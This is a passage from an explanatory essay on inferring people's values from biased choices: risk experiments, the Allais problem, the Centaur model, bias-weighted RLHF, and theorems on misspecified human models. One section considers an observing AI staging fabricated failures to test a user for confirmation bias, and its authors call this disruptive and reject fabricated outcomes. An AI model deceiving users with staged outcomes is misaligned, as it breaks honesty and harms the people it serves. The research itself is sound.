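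In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff half the time and $1 below it the other half, so someone who maximised the average payoff would take the sure amount 50 per cent of the time. The riskless version replaced the gamble with a sure payment that participants had to calculate. The table gives the percentage of choices in which people took the plainly stated amount.

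| Condition | Real gambles | Riskless versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chose without describing the options first | 76 | 64 |
| Described each option before choosing | 74 | 55 |
| – described the riskless task as risky | – | 71 |
| – did not make that mistake | – | 53 |
| Boxes in Oprea's style, shown as tickets | 78 | 60 |
| The same, with a reminder that there is no risk | 76 | 53 |
| Oprea's style, no comprehension errors | 81 | 49 |

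People's caution about real gambles hardly varied, but their caution about riskless payments almost vanished when they understood that the payments were riskless. It was strongest among those who mistook the task for a gamble, probably because they were applying their ordinary attitude to risk to a task that had no risk.

The last row also bears on Oprea's reply. If comprehension errors only identified people who put in little effort, and low effort also caused the pattern in real gambles, careful people should have been less cautious about real gambles, but they were slightly more cautious. In Oprea's own data, careful people were less cautious. Quiz errors also predicted later misunderstandings, even after participants received corrections.

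These results undermine the mirrors as evidence that caution about gambles is a mistake, but they don't show that it is a considered preference. Bernheim and colleagues could check their method, which asks people to describe the options, on the riskless tasks, where one answer is objectively right. It caught only about three quarters of the wrong choices, and the researchers expect it to catch fewer when real risk makes the problem harder.

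### Disagreement about what is rational

Kahneman and Tversky themselves thought the pattern was irrational. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, quotes them as saying in 1979 that it "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They derived the pattern from general features of perception, such as sensitivity to changes rather than levels, which they expected to find in riskless settings too. Wakker therefore thinks Oprea's results, if they hold up, support prospect theory. On this view the dispute about mirrors is partly about words, because Oprea uses "preference" for what is good for the person, while most economists use it for whatever the person chooses.

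But other experts have defended some of these choices as rational. The best-known case is a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, which can be described using an urn with 100 tickets.

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, option B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, option C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
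| Second choice, option D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and then D. Yet the 89 tickets pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. The statistician Leonard Savage held that a rational person does ignore them, a principle known as the independence axiom. Savage himself picked A and D when he first saw the problem. After laying it out as tickets, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his second choice. Allais thought there was nothing to correct, because certainty is worth something and only A offers it.

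*Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, tested which side people would take once they understood the disagreement. Students chose between gambles, read arguments in the spirit of Allais and of Savage, and then chose again. Few changed their minds, and most who had broken the axiom continued to break it. Confusion is not a very plausible explanation, since they had just read a clear statement of the rule. However, the samples were small, and Oprea cites more recent experiments in which people endorsed such axioms in the abstract and then violated them in their choices.

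Disagreement about whether the Allais pattern is an error is a bigger problem for a population prior than variation in behaviour. An observer can assume that the student who misses a deadline has misjudged the work, because almost everyone agrees on that, but there is no such agreement about choices in Allais's problem. The observer might use each person's own view after reflection, but that requires asking the person, and it assumes that a view formed after reading an argument has more authority than the choice made before it.

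### One set of choices, opposite corrections

The person in the first table values a 90 per cent chance of $25 at about $17 and a 10 per cent chance at $3.70. An assistant that knows these valuations exactly has to choose for the person between $20 for sure and the 90 per cent chance, and also between $2 for sure and the 10 per cent chance. It could treat the whole pattern as part of what the person values. It could treat only the weighting of probabilities as an error and keep the curved value function. Or it could treat both the weighting and the curvature as errors and maximise the average payoff.

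| What the assistant treats as an error | Worth of the 90% chance | Chooses | Worth of the 10% chance | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $16.99 | The $20 | $3.70 | The gamble |
| The weighting of probabilities | $22.18 | The gamble | $1.83 | The $2 |
| The weighting and the curve | $22.50 | The gamble | $2.50 | The gamble |

The first two assistants disagree about both choices. All three assistants' decompositions reproduce the person's behaviour perfectly, and they differ only in how they divide the formula between the planner and the reward function. Economists have made corrections like the second one in practice. Wakker describes work with Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto in 2001 that removed probability weighting and loss aversion from people's stated preferences to recover their "true tastes".

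Bernheim and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with real data and respectable methods. Some economists propose discarding the choices that people feel unsure about, since low confidence may signal a mistake. When participants rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, they took the safer option only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. An assistant that discarded the unsure choices would therefore conclude that people are more cautious than they seem. A second assistant that compared these choices with the same people's riskless choices, as Oprea does, would conclude that their caution is a mistake and make them bolder. A third that looked for people who misdescribed the options would find no reason to change anything.

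The confidence method also gave the opposite result for a close relative of Allais's problem. When both options' chances of paying out are divided by five, people become more willing to take the riskier one, which violates the independence axiom. This effect was 19 percentage points when people were confident in their choices and reversed (−15 points) when they were unsure. The method therefore implies that people who obey the axiom less are choosing better.

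Bernheim and colleagues then asked a new group why they had felt unsure of their choices. For half of the choices between real gambles, the most important reason was that the option they had picked was risky. A leading reason implied that they might have chosen badly for only 22 per cent of these choices. So low confidence is a poor guide to error here, and it seems to result from choosing the risky option.

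Better measurement may never fully settle whether this pattern is an error. Researchers can show that someone misunderstood an option or failed to pick the one that best met their own criteria. But if a person understands everything and still cares more about certainty than an economist thinks sensible, no further fact can prove that person wrong.

### Centaur

The largest attempt to capture how people in general choose is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They collected 160 psychology experiments, including many on choices between gambles, and wrote each one out in plain English, with the instructions and what the participant saw and did. The collection covers more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict the choices.

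The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whose data they had held out of the training. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than Llama had before the training, and better than the specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. On a typical choice, it gave a probability of about 64 per cent to what the person did, against about 57 per cent for the specialised models (converted from average log-likelihoods of −0.44 and −0.56). It also did well when the researchers gave a familiar task a new cover story, added a third option to a two-option task, or used logical reasoning problems of a kind absent from the training data.

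Critics doubt that Centaur predicts choices through a process like the one people use to make them. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give a particular response. A person would have followed the new instruction, but Centaur largely went on predicting the choices people had made under the original ones. It seems to have relied on patterns in the recorded choices rather than on the instructions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and it repeated as many as 256. A model that lacks such a basic human limit could be badly wrong about people's errors in situations unlike those in its training data.

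Even if a later model passed all these tests and predicted every choice as well as anyone could, an assistant could not use it to select a row from the table above, because all three rows predict the same choices. Christiano's point about prediction applies even to a model that has learned from 60,000 people.

A language model has another source of information, because its training text includes a great deal of what people write about mistakes, regrets and good decisions. This is closer to Armstrong's suggestion of giving an AI system psychology research to read. Researchers could also record what people choose after hearing the arguments, as Slovic and Tversky did, and train a model to predict each person's second choice. Somebody would still have to decide that the second choice shows what the person values and that the first was the error.

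## Biased feedback to AI systems: weighting it and testing for it

Developers of language models routinely infer what people value from their choices. They ask people, called annotators, to compare two answers to the same prompt, and use the comparisons in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

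logistic(β·(r(A) − r(B)))

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options, and developers usually fix β at the same value for every annotator and every comparison.

This treats errors as random. Random errors matter little when there are enough comparisons, but shared biases do not average out. In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read that Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If most annotators make this mistake, the reward model will give the wrong answer a higher score, and the language model will learn to produce it.

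Real annotators also seem to err in particular directions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found systematic inconsistencies in two RLHF data sets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

### Giving suspect judgements less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one judgement to the next. A second language model, used as a judge, receives the prompt, both answers and the annotator's choice. It estimates the probability D_f that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, which then sets the weight:

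β = logistic(k·(θ − D_f))

Here θ is the value of D_f at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the larger of their two experiments, k = 30 and θ = 0.40. A choice with D_f = 0.3 has β = logistic(3) = 0.953, and a choice with D_f = 0.5 has β = logistic(−3) = 0.047. A difference of 0.2 in the judge's estimate therefore changes the weight about twentyfold.

Suppose three annotators choose the biased answer to a question and one chooses the correct answer. Early in training the two answers have similar scores, and each judgement raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's in proportion to the judgement's β. If every judgement has the same β, the three biased choices outweigh the correct one, and changing that β only rescales the scores. If the judge instead gives each biased choice a β of 0.047 and the correct choice a β of 0.953, the biased choices have a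 combined weight of 0.141, so the correct answer gets the higher score.

Horter and colleagues simulated the human annotators in their experiments. They used two sets of test questions whose correct answers they could identify. The first, BRU, comes from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases. The second, CogBias, comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) and has 30,000 tests of 30 biases. Horter and colleagues used 29 of those biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, and had the simulated annotators prefer the biased answer three times in four. They then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model.

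Before this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4 per cent of the CogBias test questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, including in two further runs that used a different share of biased labels.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 (%) | Correct answers with β set by the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

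At three to one, other fixed values of β did no better than 1, as expected from the argument above, and neither did random values. On BRU, the method raised accuracy from about 10 per cent with a fixed β to 49.2 per cent. That was 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions, so this lead could be chance. Training on CogBias barely affected the model's performance on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of factual accuracy.

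The CogBias average combines large gains on biases the judge could recognise with almost no gain on those it couldn't. For the 21 biases on which the judge identified the biased answer more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most one point.

Knowing only that a question tends to mislead people did not help either. When Horter and colleagues based β on the question alone, accuracy on BRU was 9.4 per cent, about the same as with a fixed β. Both answers to a question then get the same weight, so the majority answer still prevails. When they based β on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6 per cent. A population prior that recorded only where people go wrong would also fail, because the learner has to know which answer is the mistake.

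The method discards biased feedback instead of correcting it. A β near zero describes someone who chooses at random, but the simulated annotators chose the biased answer three times in four. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that the method could have learned something from those choices if it had modelled the bias accurately.

### Where the judge's standard comes from

For CogBias, the judge was a small model related to the one being trained, and on some biases it could consistently rate the correct answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues therefore labelled 20 examples of each bias and reversed the judge's ratings wherever they were backwards. After this correction, the judge picked out the biased answer 82.2 per cent of the time.

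This is the mirror-image problem on a small scale. The judge could sort answers into two kinds, but establishing which kind was the error required labels, much as Shah and colleagues needed known rewards or an assumption of near-competence. Horter and colleagues also used labelled data to choose k and θ. Both the labels and the idea of bias that the judge learned from its training text are normative assumptions.

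Hardly anyone would dispute the label in Linda's case, but other labels are easier to dispute. Malberg and colleagues started with a list of 188 biases and kept mainly those that management publications mention most often. Their test for loss aversion offers a choice between a sure gain of *a* and a coin flip that wins λ·*a* or loses *a*, where λ is greater than 2. They count consistently taking the sure gain as a bias.

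If a = $100 and λ = 2.5, the coin flip wins $250 or loses $100, an average gain of $75, so the sure $100 is both safer and worth more. The published condition on λ would still let the test count the sure $100 as the biased choice. The flip has the higher average only if λ is above 3. Even with λ = 4, when the flip averages $150, someone might prefer the sure $100 after careful thought, and researchers disagree about whether that would be an error. An annotator with this preference could have their feedback reduced to a twentieth of its normal weight.

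The creators of the data sets give further reasons for caution. Zhong and colleagues argue that some biases are useful shortcuts and that trying to remove every bias is a mistake. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models, and all of them showed some of the biases in their collection, so a model used as a judge may share the error it is supposed to detect. Horter and colleagues, however, expect recognising a bias to be easier than avoiding it, since a model's training text probably contains many descriptions of biases. The judge's results support this for most of the 29 biases.

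Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's explicit feedback risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. However, the research on gambles shows that experiments can firmly establish a pattern without settling whether it is a mistake.

They also assume that a true preference lies behind each biased choice. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. There may be no underlying preference to recover from such answers, though giving them less weight seems sensible.

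### Two students who behave identically

Horter and colleagues could check their judge because they knew which answers were correct. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider an observer that doesn't know the correct answers and has to work out from a user's repeated choices alone whether the user is biased.

They model the user's situation as a *bandit* problem. The user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability that the user doesn't know. The user's belief about each option's success rate is a Beta(a, b) distribution. It might start at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to a, each failure adds 1 to b, and the estimated success rate is a/(a + b). In every round, the user draws a success rate at random from each belief and picks the option with the highest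 draw. This rule, called *Thompson sampling*, favours options that have done well but still sometimes picks uncertain ones.

The user updates these beliefs correctly, and the bias affects only what the user perceives. With a *static* bias, the user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really works with probability μ then seems to work with probability

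ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

Suppose a student can revise by self-testing or by rereading notes, and judges each session by how easy it felt. Sessions that teach the student something tend to feel hard, so only 30 per cent of them seem successful (u = 0.3), while 80 per cent of useless sessions seem successful (v = 0.8). A second student judges every session accurately but learns differently. The values of u and v come from one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, but the students and their success rates are invented.

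| | Really works for the biased student | Seems to work for the biased student | Really works for the unbiased student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | 80% | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 40% | 40% |
| Rereading | 20% | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 70% | 70% |

Both students start without an opinion about either method. If the first session is self-testing, each student has a 40 per cent chance of counting it as a success. A student who does so now has the belief Beta(2, 1) about self-testing, and will choose it again with probability 2/3. After a perceived failure, the probability is 1/3. Overall, each student chooses self-testing for the second session with probability

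0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3 ≈ 0.47

Biechy and colleagues prove by induction that any sequence of choices is as likely from one student as from the other, however long the observer watches. If the two students have perceived the same successes and failures so far, they have the same beliefs and choose each method with the same probability. Whichever method they choose, the next session also has the same chance of seeming successful to each student.

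Both students will come to prefer rereading. An assistant that encourages it will help the unbiased student and harm the biased one, for whom self-testing works four times as often. If the observer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the student is unbiased, the odds remain 4 to 1 after any number of sessions. Biechy and colleagues confirmed this with simulated users. Standard classifiers trained on up to 800 choices by each user were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

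Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem relied on planners that could do anything, but this observer knows the user's initial beliefs and knows that the user wants successes, learns by Bayes' rule and chooses by Thompson sampling. It doesn't know how the user perceives outcomes or how well the options work, and these two gaps are enough to prevent identification. An observer who also saw the real outcomes, such as the students' test results, could tell the user's perception apart from how well the options work.

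Knowledge about other people could help the observer set the starting odds. If self-testing works better for nearly everyone, a student who settles on rereading is probably biased. But the observer can't get this knowledge from other students' choices alone. Biechy and colleagues point out that a whole population of biased users can look like an unbiased population with different success rates, unless the observer assumes some limit on how success rates vary from person to person. The relabelling argument about a shared planner is similar, but it concerns reward functions instead of success rates.

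### Exposing confirmation bias with failures

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is different because it grows with confidence. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the user recognises every success, but the probability of recognising a failure is at most

C·(1 − m)^p

where m is the user's current estimate of the option's success rate, and C and p set the strength of the bias. With C = 1 and p = 2, someone who expects an option to work half the time notices at most a quarter of its failures, and someone who expects it to work 90 per cent of the time notices at most one in a hundred.

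A few early successes can therefore keep a user stuck on an inferior option. They raise the user's confidence, which leads the user to count later failures as successes and become more confident still. In one simulation of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 became stuck on an option that worked half the time, although another worked 80 per cent of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the loss from choosing inferior options was 17 times as high for biased users as for unbiased ones.

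Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can expose this bias by making the user's favoured option fail many times in a row. A user with the belief Beta(5, 1) estimates the option's success rate at 0.83. After 16 staged failures, an unbiased user has the belief Beta(5, 17), estimates the rate at 0.23, and will probably switch. A biased user who mistakes every failure for a success has the belief Beta(21, 1), estimates the rate at 0.95, and will almost certainly stay. If the user starts out confident enough, a finite run of failures makes the next choice alone a reliable test of bias.

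In simulations, the test reached 95 per cent accuracy after about 16 rounds, far fewer than the 260 that would be sufficient according to the theorem's formula. In a gentler version, the observer cannot force the user to pick the option and makes it fail only when the user chooses it. This took 27 rounds but gave unbiased users fewer failures, 9.6 on average compared with 16.1, because they soon gave up on the option. Biased users keep choosing it, so they experience more of the failures.

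These simulated users were extremely biased. With the settings used (C = 0.01 and p = 2), a user who starts with an estimate of 0.83 notices about one failure in 3,600. With C = 3, the user initially notices one in 12, and the two versions of the test took 18 and 34 rounds. With C = 4, the user initially notices one in nine. The forced version took 24 rounds, and the gentler one did not reach 95 per cent accuracy within 600 rounds. Each failure a user notices lowers their confidence and makes the next one easier to notice, so a mildly biased user soon starts to react like an unbiased one.

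Nobody has tried the test on people, but Biechy and colleagues measured how often a small language model, Qwen3-4B, reported failures as successes when it played the user. It did so for at most 35 per cent of failures, even when given high expectations. A bias this weak is well outside the range that the theorem covers.

Staged failures can also miss a static bias. A student who overlooks half of all successes but always recognises a failure (u = 0.5, v = 0) will think that methods which work 80 and 40 per cent of the time work only 40 and 20 per cent of the time. An unbiased student whose methods really do work at those lower rates would react to every staged failure in the same way, so the observer's odds don't change. A run of guaranteed successes would distinguish the two students, because the biased one would overlook half of them. The observer therefore needs some idea of the likely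 bias before choosing a test.

The result also depends on knowing how much experience the user has. A user whose belief is Beta(500, 100) starts with the same estimate as one whose belief is Beta(5, 1), 0.83, but 16 staged failures reduce it only to 0.81. This user reasons perfectly and will probably carry on with the option, so an observer who assumed Beta(5, 1) would mistake the persistence for confirmation bias. The user would also be right to ignore the failures, because they were staged. Biechy and colleagues mention habits, changing goals and strategic behaviour as other reasons for persisting.

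### Shared knowledge or a personal test

Horter and colleagues' method requires no extra work from the annotator and needs only a single comparison. But the judge has no information about the annotator, so two people who choose the same answer to the same question get the same weight, even if one has much better reasons. Collecting more feedback of the same kind does not lead the judge to give it more weight.

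A user's response to a run of failures is evidence about whether that user is biased. Suppose the observer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a user is unbiased, and that the test is right 95 per cent of the time for both types of user. If the user sticks with the failing option, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of bias by 19 (0.95/0.05), bringing them to almost 5 to 1. Watching the same user for years might not have shifted the odds this far, at least for a static bias. It is still unknown whether passive observation can reveal confirmation bias.

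The drawback is that someone who may have done nothing wrong has to go through a series of failures. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 in a row far too disruptive for real use, and say that AI systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have consented to, with evidence they can verify. For example, the student could take a short quiz after each revision session. This would be honest and would show the observer the real outcomes, which would also help to reveal a static bias.

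The personal test still needs a normative assumption, although a less controversial one than some of the CogBias labels require. It assumes that the user wants to succeed and that misperceiving an outcome is an error. If the student rereads notes to relax, and cares more about relaxing than about learning the material, the quiz results do not show that rereading is a mistake.

Biechy and colleagues suggest that population data could be enough to classify most users, so that only the few ambiguous cases would need a test. This would spare most people the inconvenience. But a user who was confidently misclassified would not count as ambiguous, and so would never get the test that could correct the mistake.

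## How wrong the assumed pattern of error may be

A prior drawn from many people will never describe one person exactly. Gradually improving models of human error can make value learning more reliable if small mismatches cause only small errors in the inferred values, but it may not help much if they can cause large ones. Chan and colleagues' simulations were encouraging, since an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did well, but simulations can't show how far this result extends.

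Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a theorem for each possibility. Their observer describes the reward function by one or more numbers θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. It picks the θ that would make the person's recorded actions most likely if the assumed planner were correct. The error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. To measure misspecification, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

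D = Σ P(a)·log(P(a)/Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability the model assigns to that action. D is zero if P and Q are equal for every action. If the person picks one of two options 80 per cent of the time and the model assigns that option a probability of 73 per cent, D is about 0.013.

Both theorems assume that the reward is identifiable given the right planner. This sets aside the potentials described earlier, which leave behaviour unchanged even when everyone agrees on the planner. Hong and colleagues call the assumption strong, but treat identifiability as a separate question.

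### A person constructed to mislead

The pessimistic result, Theorem 2, applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed planner, any set of recorded actions and any limit on D, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation but whose inferred θ is wrong by at least half the range of possible values.

To construct this person, Hong and colleagues let the observer infer θ from the data, then choose a true θ far from the inferred value. The person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts for the true θ, but strongly favours actions in a very narrow band around each recorded action. The recorded actions are therefore the ones this person is most likely to take, although the bands are too narrow to affect D much.

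Suppose the model predicts that pedal pressures will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the person is 1,000 times as likely as predicted to choose a pressure within a band one millionth wide. D is then only about 0.006. But the person chooses a pressure in that band only once in 1,000 presses, so ten recorded presses would all fall in it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The theorem requires both a very odd person and very unrepresentative data, and Hong and colleagues think it is unlikely to matter in practice.

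### When the error stays in proportion

Theorem 3 is the optimistic result:

average squared error ≤ (2/c) · average D

The average on the left is over the data sets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations the person actually encounters.

The theorem requires behaviour to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. So once an action has started to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. In Hong and colleagues' example, making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

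With unlimited data, the observer infers the θ that best fits the behaviour. This θ can fit better than the true one by at most D, because D measures how far the model with the true θ falls short of a perfect fit. Log-concavity means that moving a distance x away from the best-fitting θ worsens the fit by at least (c/2)·x². So if x is the distance from the inferred θ to the true one, (c/2)·x² can't exceed D, and x² can't exceed (2/c)·D.

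This version of the argument requires only the assumed planner to be log-concave, which researchers could check in advance. Hong and colleagues also require the person's own planner to be log-concave. The argument here applies to the person with the pedal too, so if the assumed planner is log-concave, a long enough recording would bring the inferred θ close to the true one.

The bound's usefulness depends on c. Suppose one option is worth θ and the other nothing, and the observer assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The curve bends at the rate P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first option, so it is nearly straight when P is close to 0 or 1. The table compares two hypothetical people who choose the first option slightly more often than the model predicts, with c taken over values of θ up to the inferred one.

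| | Fairly even choice | Lopsided choice |
|---|---|---|
| True θ | 1 | 4 |
| How often the model expects the first option | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| How often the person chooses it | 80% | 99% |
| Inferred θ | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| D | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Squared error | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Bound from Theorem 3 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The model fits the second person's behaviour much better, but the error in the inferred value is more than twice as large. A close fit is therefore weaker evidence that the inferred value is accurate when people nearly always do the same thing.

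Ordinary planners can also fail to be log-concave. In Hong and colleagues' counterexample, someone at the centre of a 3×3 grid can move up, which is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is greater. Moving up is the best choice only when θ is at most 4 or at least 6. If the person usually moves up, θ might be 2 or 8, and a slight change in behaviour could shift the best fit from one to the other. The same could happen whenever people have two very different reasons for doing the same thing.

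### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues used three small grid worlds to test how errors in inferred values grow. A simulated person could go past lava to a distant goal worth 3, or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Moves slipped in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, and assumed the person planned almost rationally. But the simulated people either underestimated the risk of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. In both cases, the error in the observer's estimate of the goal's value rose with D, but less than proportionally.

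For these two biases, Hong and colleagues also proved that D is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. In these grids, if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is 0.97, the formula allows D to be as high as 500, which is too high to be a useful limit. The experiments are better evidence than the formula that such mistakes are tolerable.

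They found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others had not finished learning the game, though each of these learners stayed at one stage of training. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a 2026 paper, studies inference from people whose behaviour changes as they learn, a case that earlier models of suboptimal behaviour mostly left out.

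Hong and colleagues recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten and used it as the "person" whose goal, the position of the landing pad, the observer had to infer. The observer's model of this person began as a nearly optimal player. As the model became more like the network, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

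This is encouraging, but the test was easy in some respects. The observer had to infer only one number, and its model moved straight towards the correct model, whereas researchers in practice might fix one bias and introduce another. Because the test pooled the ten players, it also can't show how well a model of the group works for any one of them.

### Which departures each planner tolerates

Skalse and Abate approached the problem from the other direction, by asking how a person may differ from the assumed planner without misleading the observer. Let p be the assumed planner and q the person's real one. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R′ that satisfies

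p(R′) = q(R)

where R is the true reward function. Skalse and Abate consider two standards for R′. The weaker one requires R′ to have the same best policies as R. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if an assistant can't achieve the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

They prove that, provided p itself doesn't confuse reward functions that differ in the relevant way, the observer is safe if and only if

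q(R) = p(t(R))

for every R, where t is a change to the reward function that is harmless by the chosen standard. In other words, the person has to behave exactly as the assumed planner would with harmlessly altered values. This is the relabelling argument again, except that here the observer knows which planner to assume and the question is whether the relabelling does any damage.

| Assumed planner | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
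|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are always the most likely and every action has some chance | A different β |
| Maximum-entropy | Those equivalent to a change of rewards that leaves the best policies the same | A different weight α |

Inference is least sensitive to a wrong assumption when the assumed planner is Boltzmann-rational. A wrong β only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds only if β is the same in every situation. If a student is careful in exams and careless when revising, the observer can still find the best policy but may rank the others wrongly.

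Even the weaker standard excludes many systematic biases, because they can make the wrong action the most likely one. If Alice really prefers the café but usually gives in at the door of the doughnut shop, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is not guaranteed to learn her preference.

The maximum-entropy planner maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its choices random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of why this planner might resemble a fallible person. A route with several train changes may be slightly faster than a direct train, but only for someone who catches every connection. A person who sometimes makes mistakes may sensibly take the direct train, so their most likely choice may not be the best one for a perfect planner.

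They also give reasons to expect similar results for more realistic planners. If behaviour changes continuously with the rewards and isn't the same for all of them, it must depend on the overall size of the rewards. An observer can therefore often misjudge this scale without harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from November 2026, proves that the error also stays bounded when someone behaves exactly as the assumed planner would with slightly different rewards. The proof doesn't cover people whose biases can't be reproduced by a small change in the planner's rewards.

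### Slightly wrong about time or the world

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can't be sure of learning which policies are best. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that even a nearly correct factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct results, though they had earlier supposed it would.

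Error here is a distance between two reward functions. It is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one, however slightly, then in any environment where actions make a difference, some reward functions lead to an error of about 0.5 or more.

Suppose, for example, that a course takes 91 units of effort now and brings a benefit of 100 in a year. Someone with a discount factor of 0.92 would value the course at 0.92 × 100 − 91 = 1 and take it. The person we observe uses 0.90, values it at −1 and usually declines. Suppose also that this extra impatience is an error. An observer who knows the effort required, but wrongly assumes that the person uses 0.92, will infer a benefit of 97.8 instead of 100, because 0.92 × 97.8 − 91 is about −1.

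The inferred benefit is only 2 per cent too low, but an assistant that relies on it will advise against a course the person should take. The error is small relative to the benefit by Hong and colleagues' measure, but it is the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's, because the ranking of the two options has reversed. Even if the two discount factors were closer, the same reversal would occur with a more finely balanced course.

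In this case, the bad advice leaves the person only 1 unit worse off, but small mistakes about discounting can do more harm over long periods. If the benefit came after 30 years, the observer would infer a value of about 52 instead of 100.

Wrong beliefs about the world cause a similar problem. Suppose a person believes the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight ahead, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome. Another takes away 1 point for going straight and gives 2 points for either diagonal. The person expects an average of 1 point from the step under both, so they act the same way. If the floor is not slippery, every step goes straight, and stepping right earns 1 point under the first reward function but loses 1 point under the second. Even an observer who knew about the false belief couldn't tell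 which reward function the person had.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide class of planners, arbitrarily small mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes can cause such failures. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, a paper from June 2026, reaches a milder conclusion for a learner that uses people's comparisons. With suitable settings, the error from the learner's mistaken beliefs about the hidden state of the world shrinks roughly with the square root of the mistake, so halving that error requires beliefs about four times as accurate.

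A small error in the assumed pattern can also reverse the inferred preference when a person is nearly indifferent. If two options differ by 0.01, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the better one 50.25 per cent of the time. A habit that lowers this to 49.75 per cent makes the observer infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that very weak preferences may not be a serious concern, but they show that excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't solve the problem, because large numbers in a reward function can almost entirely cancel out.

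### What a better prior would improve

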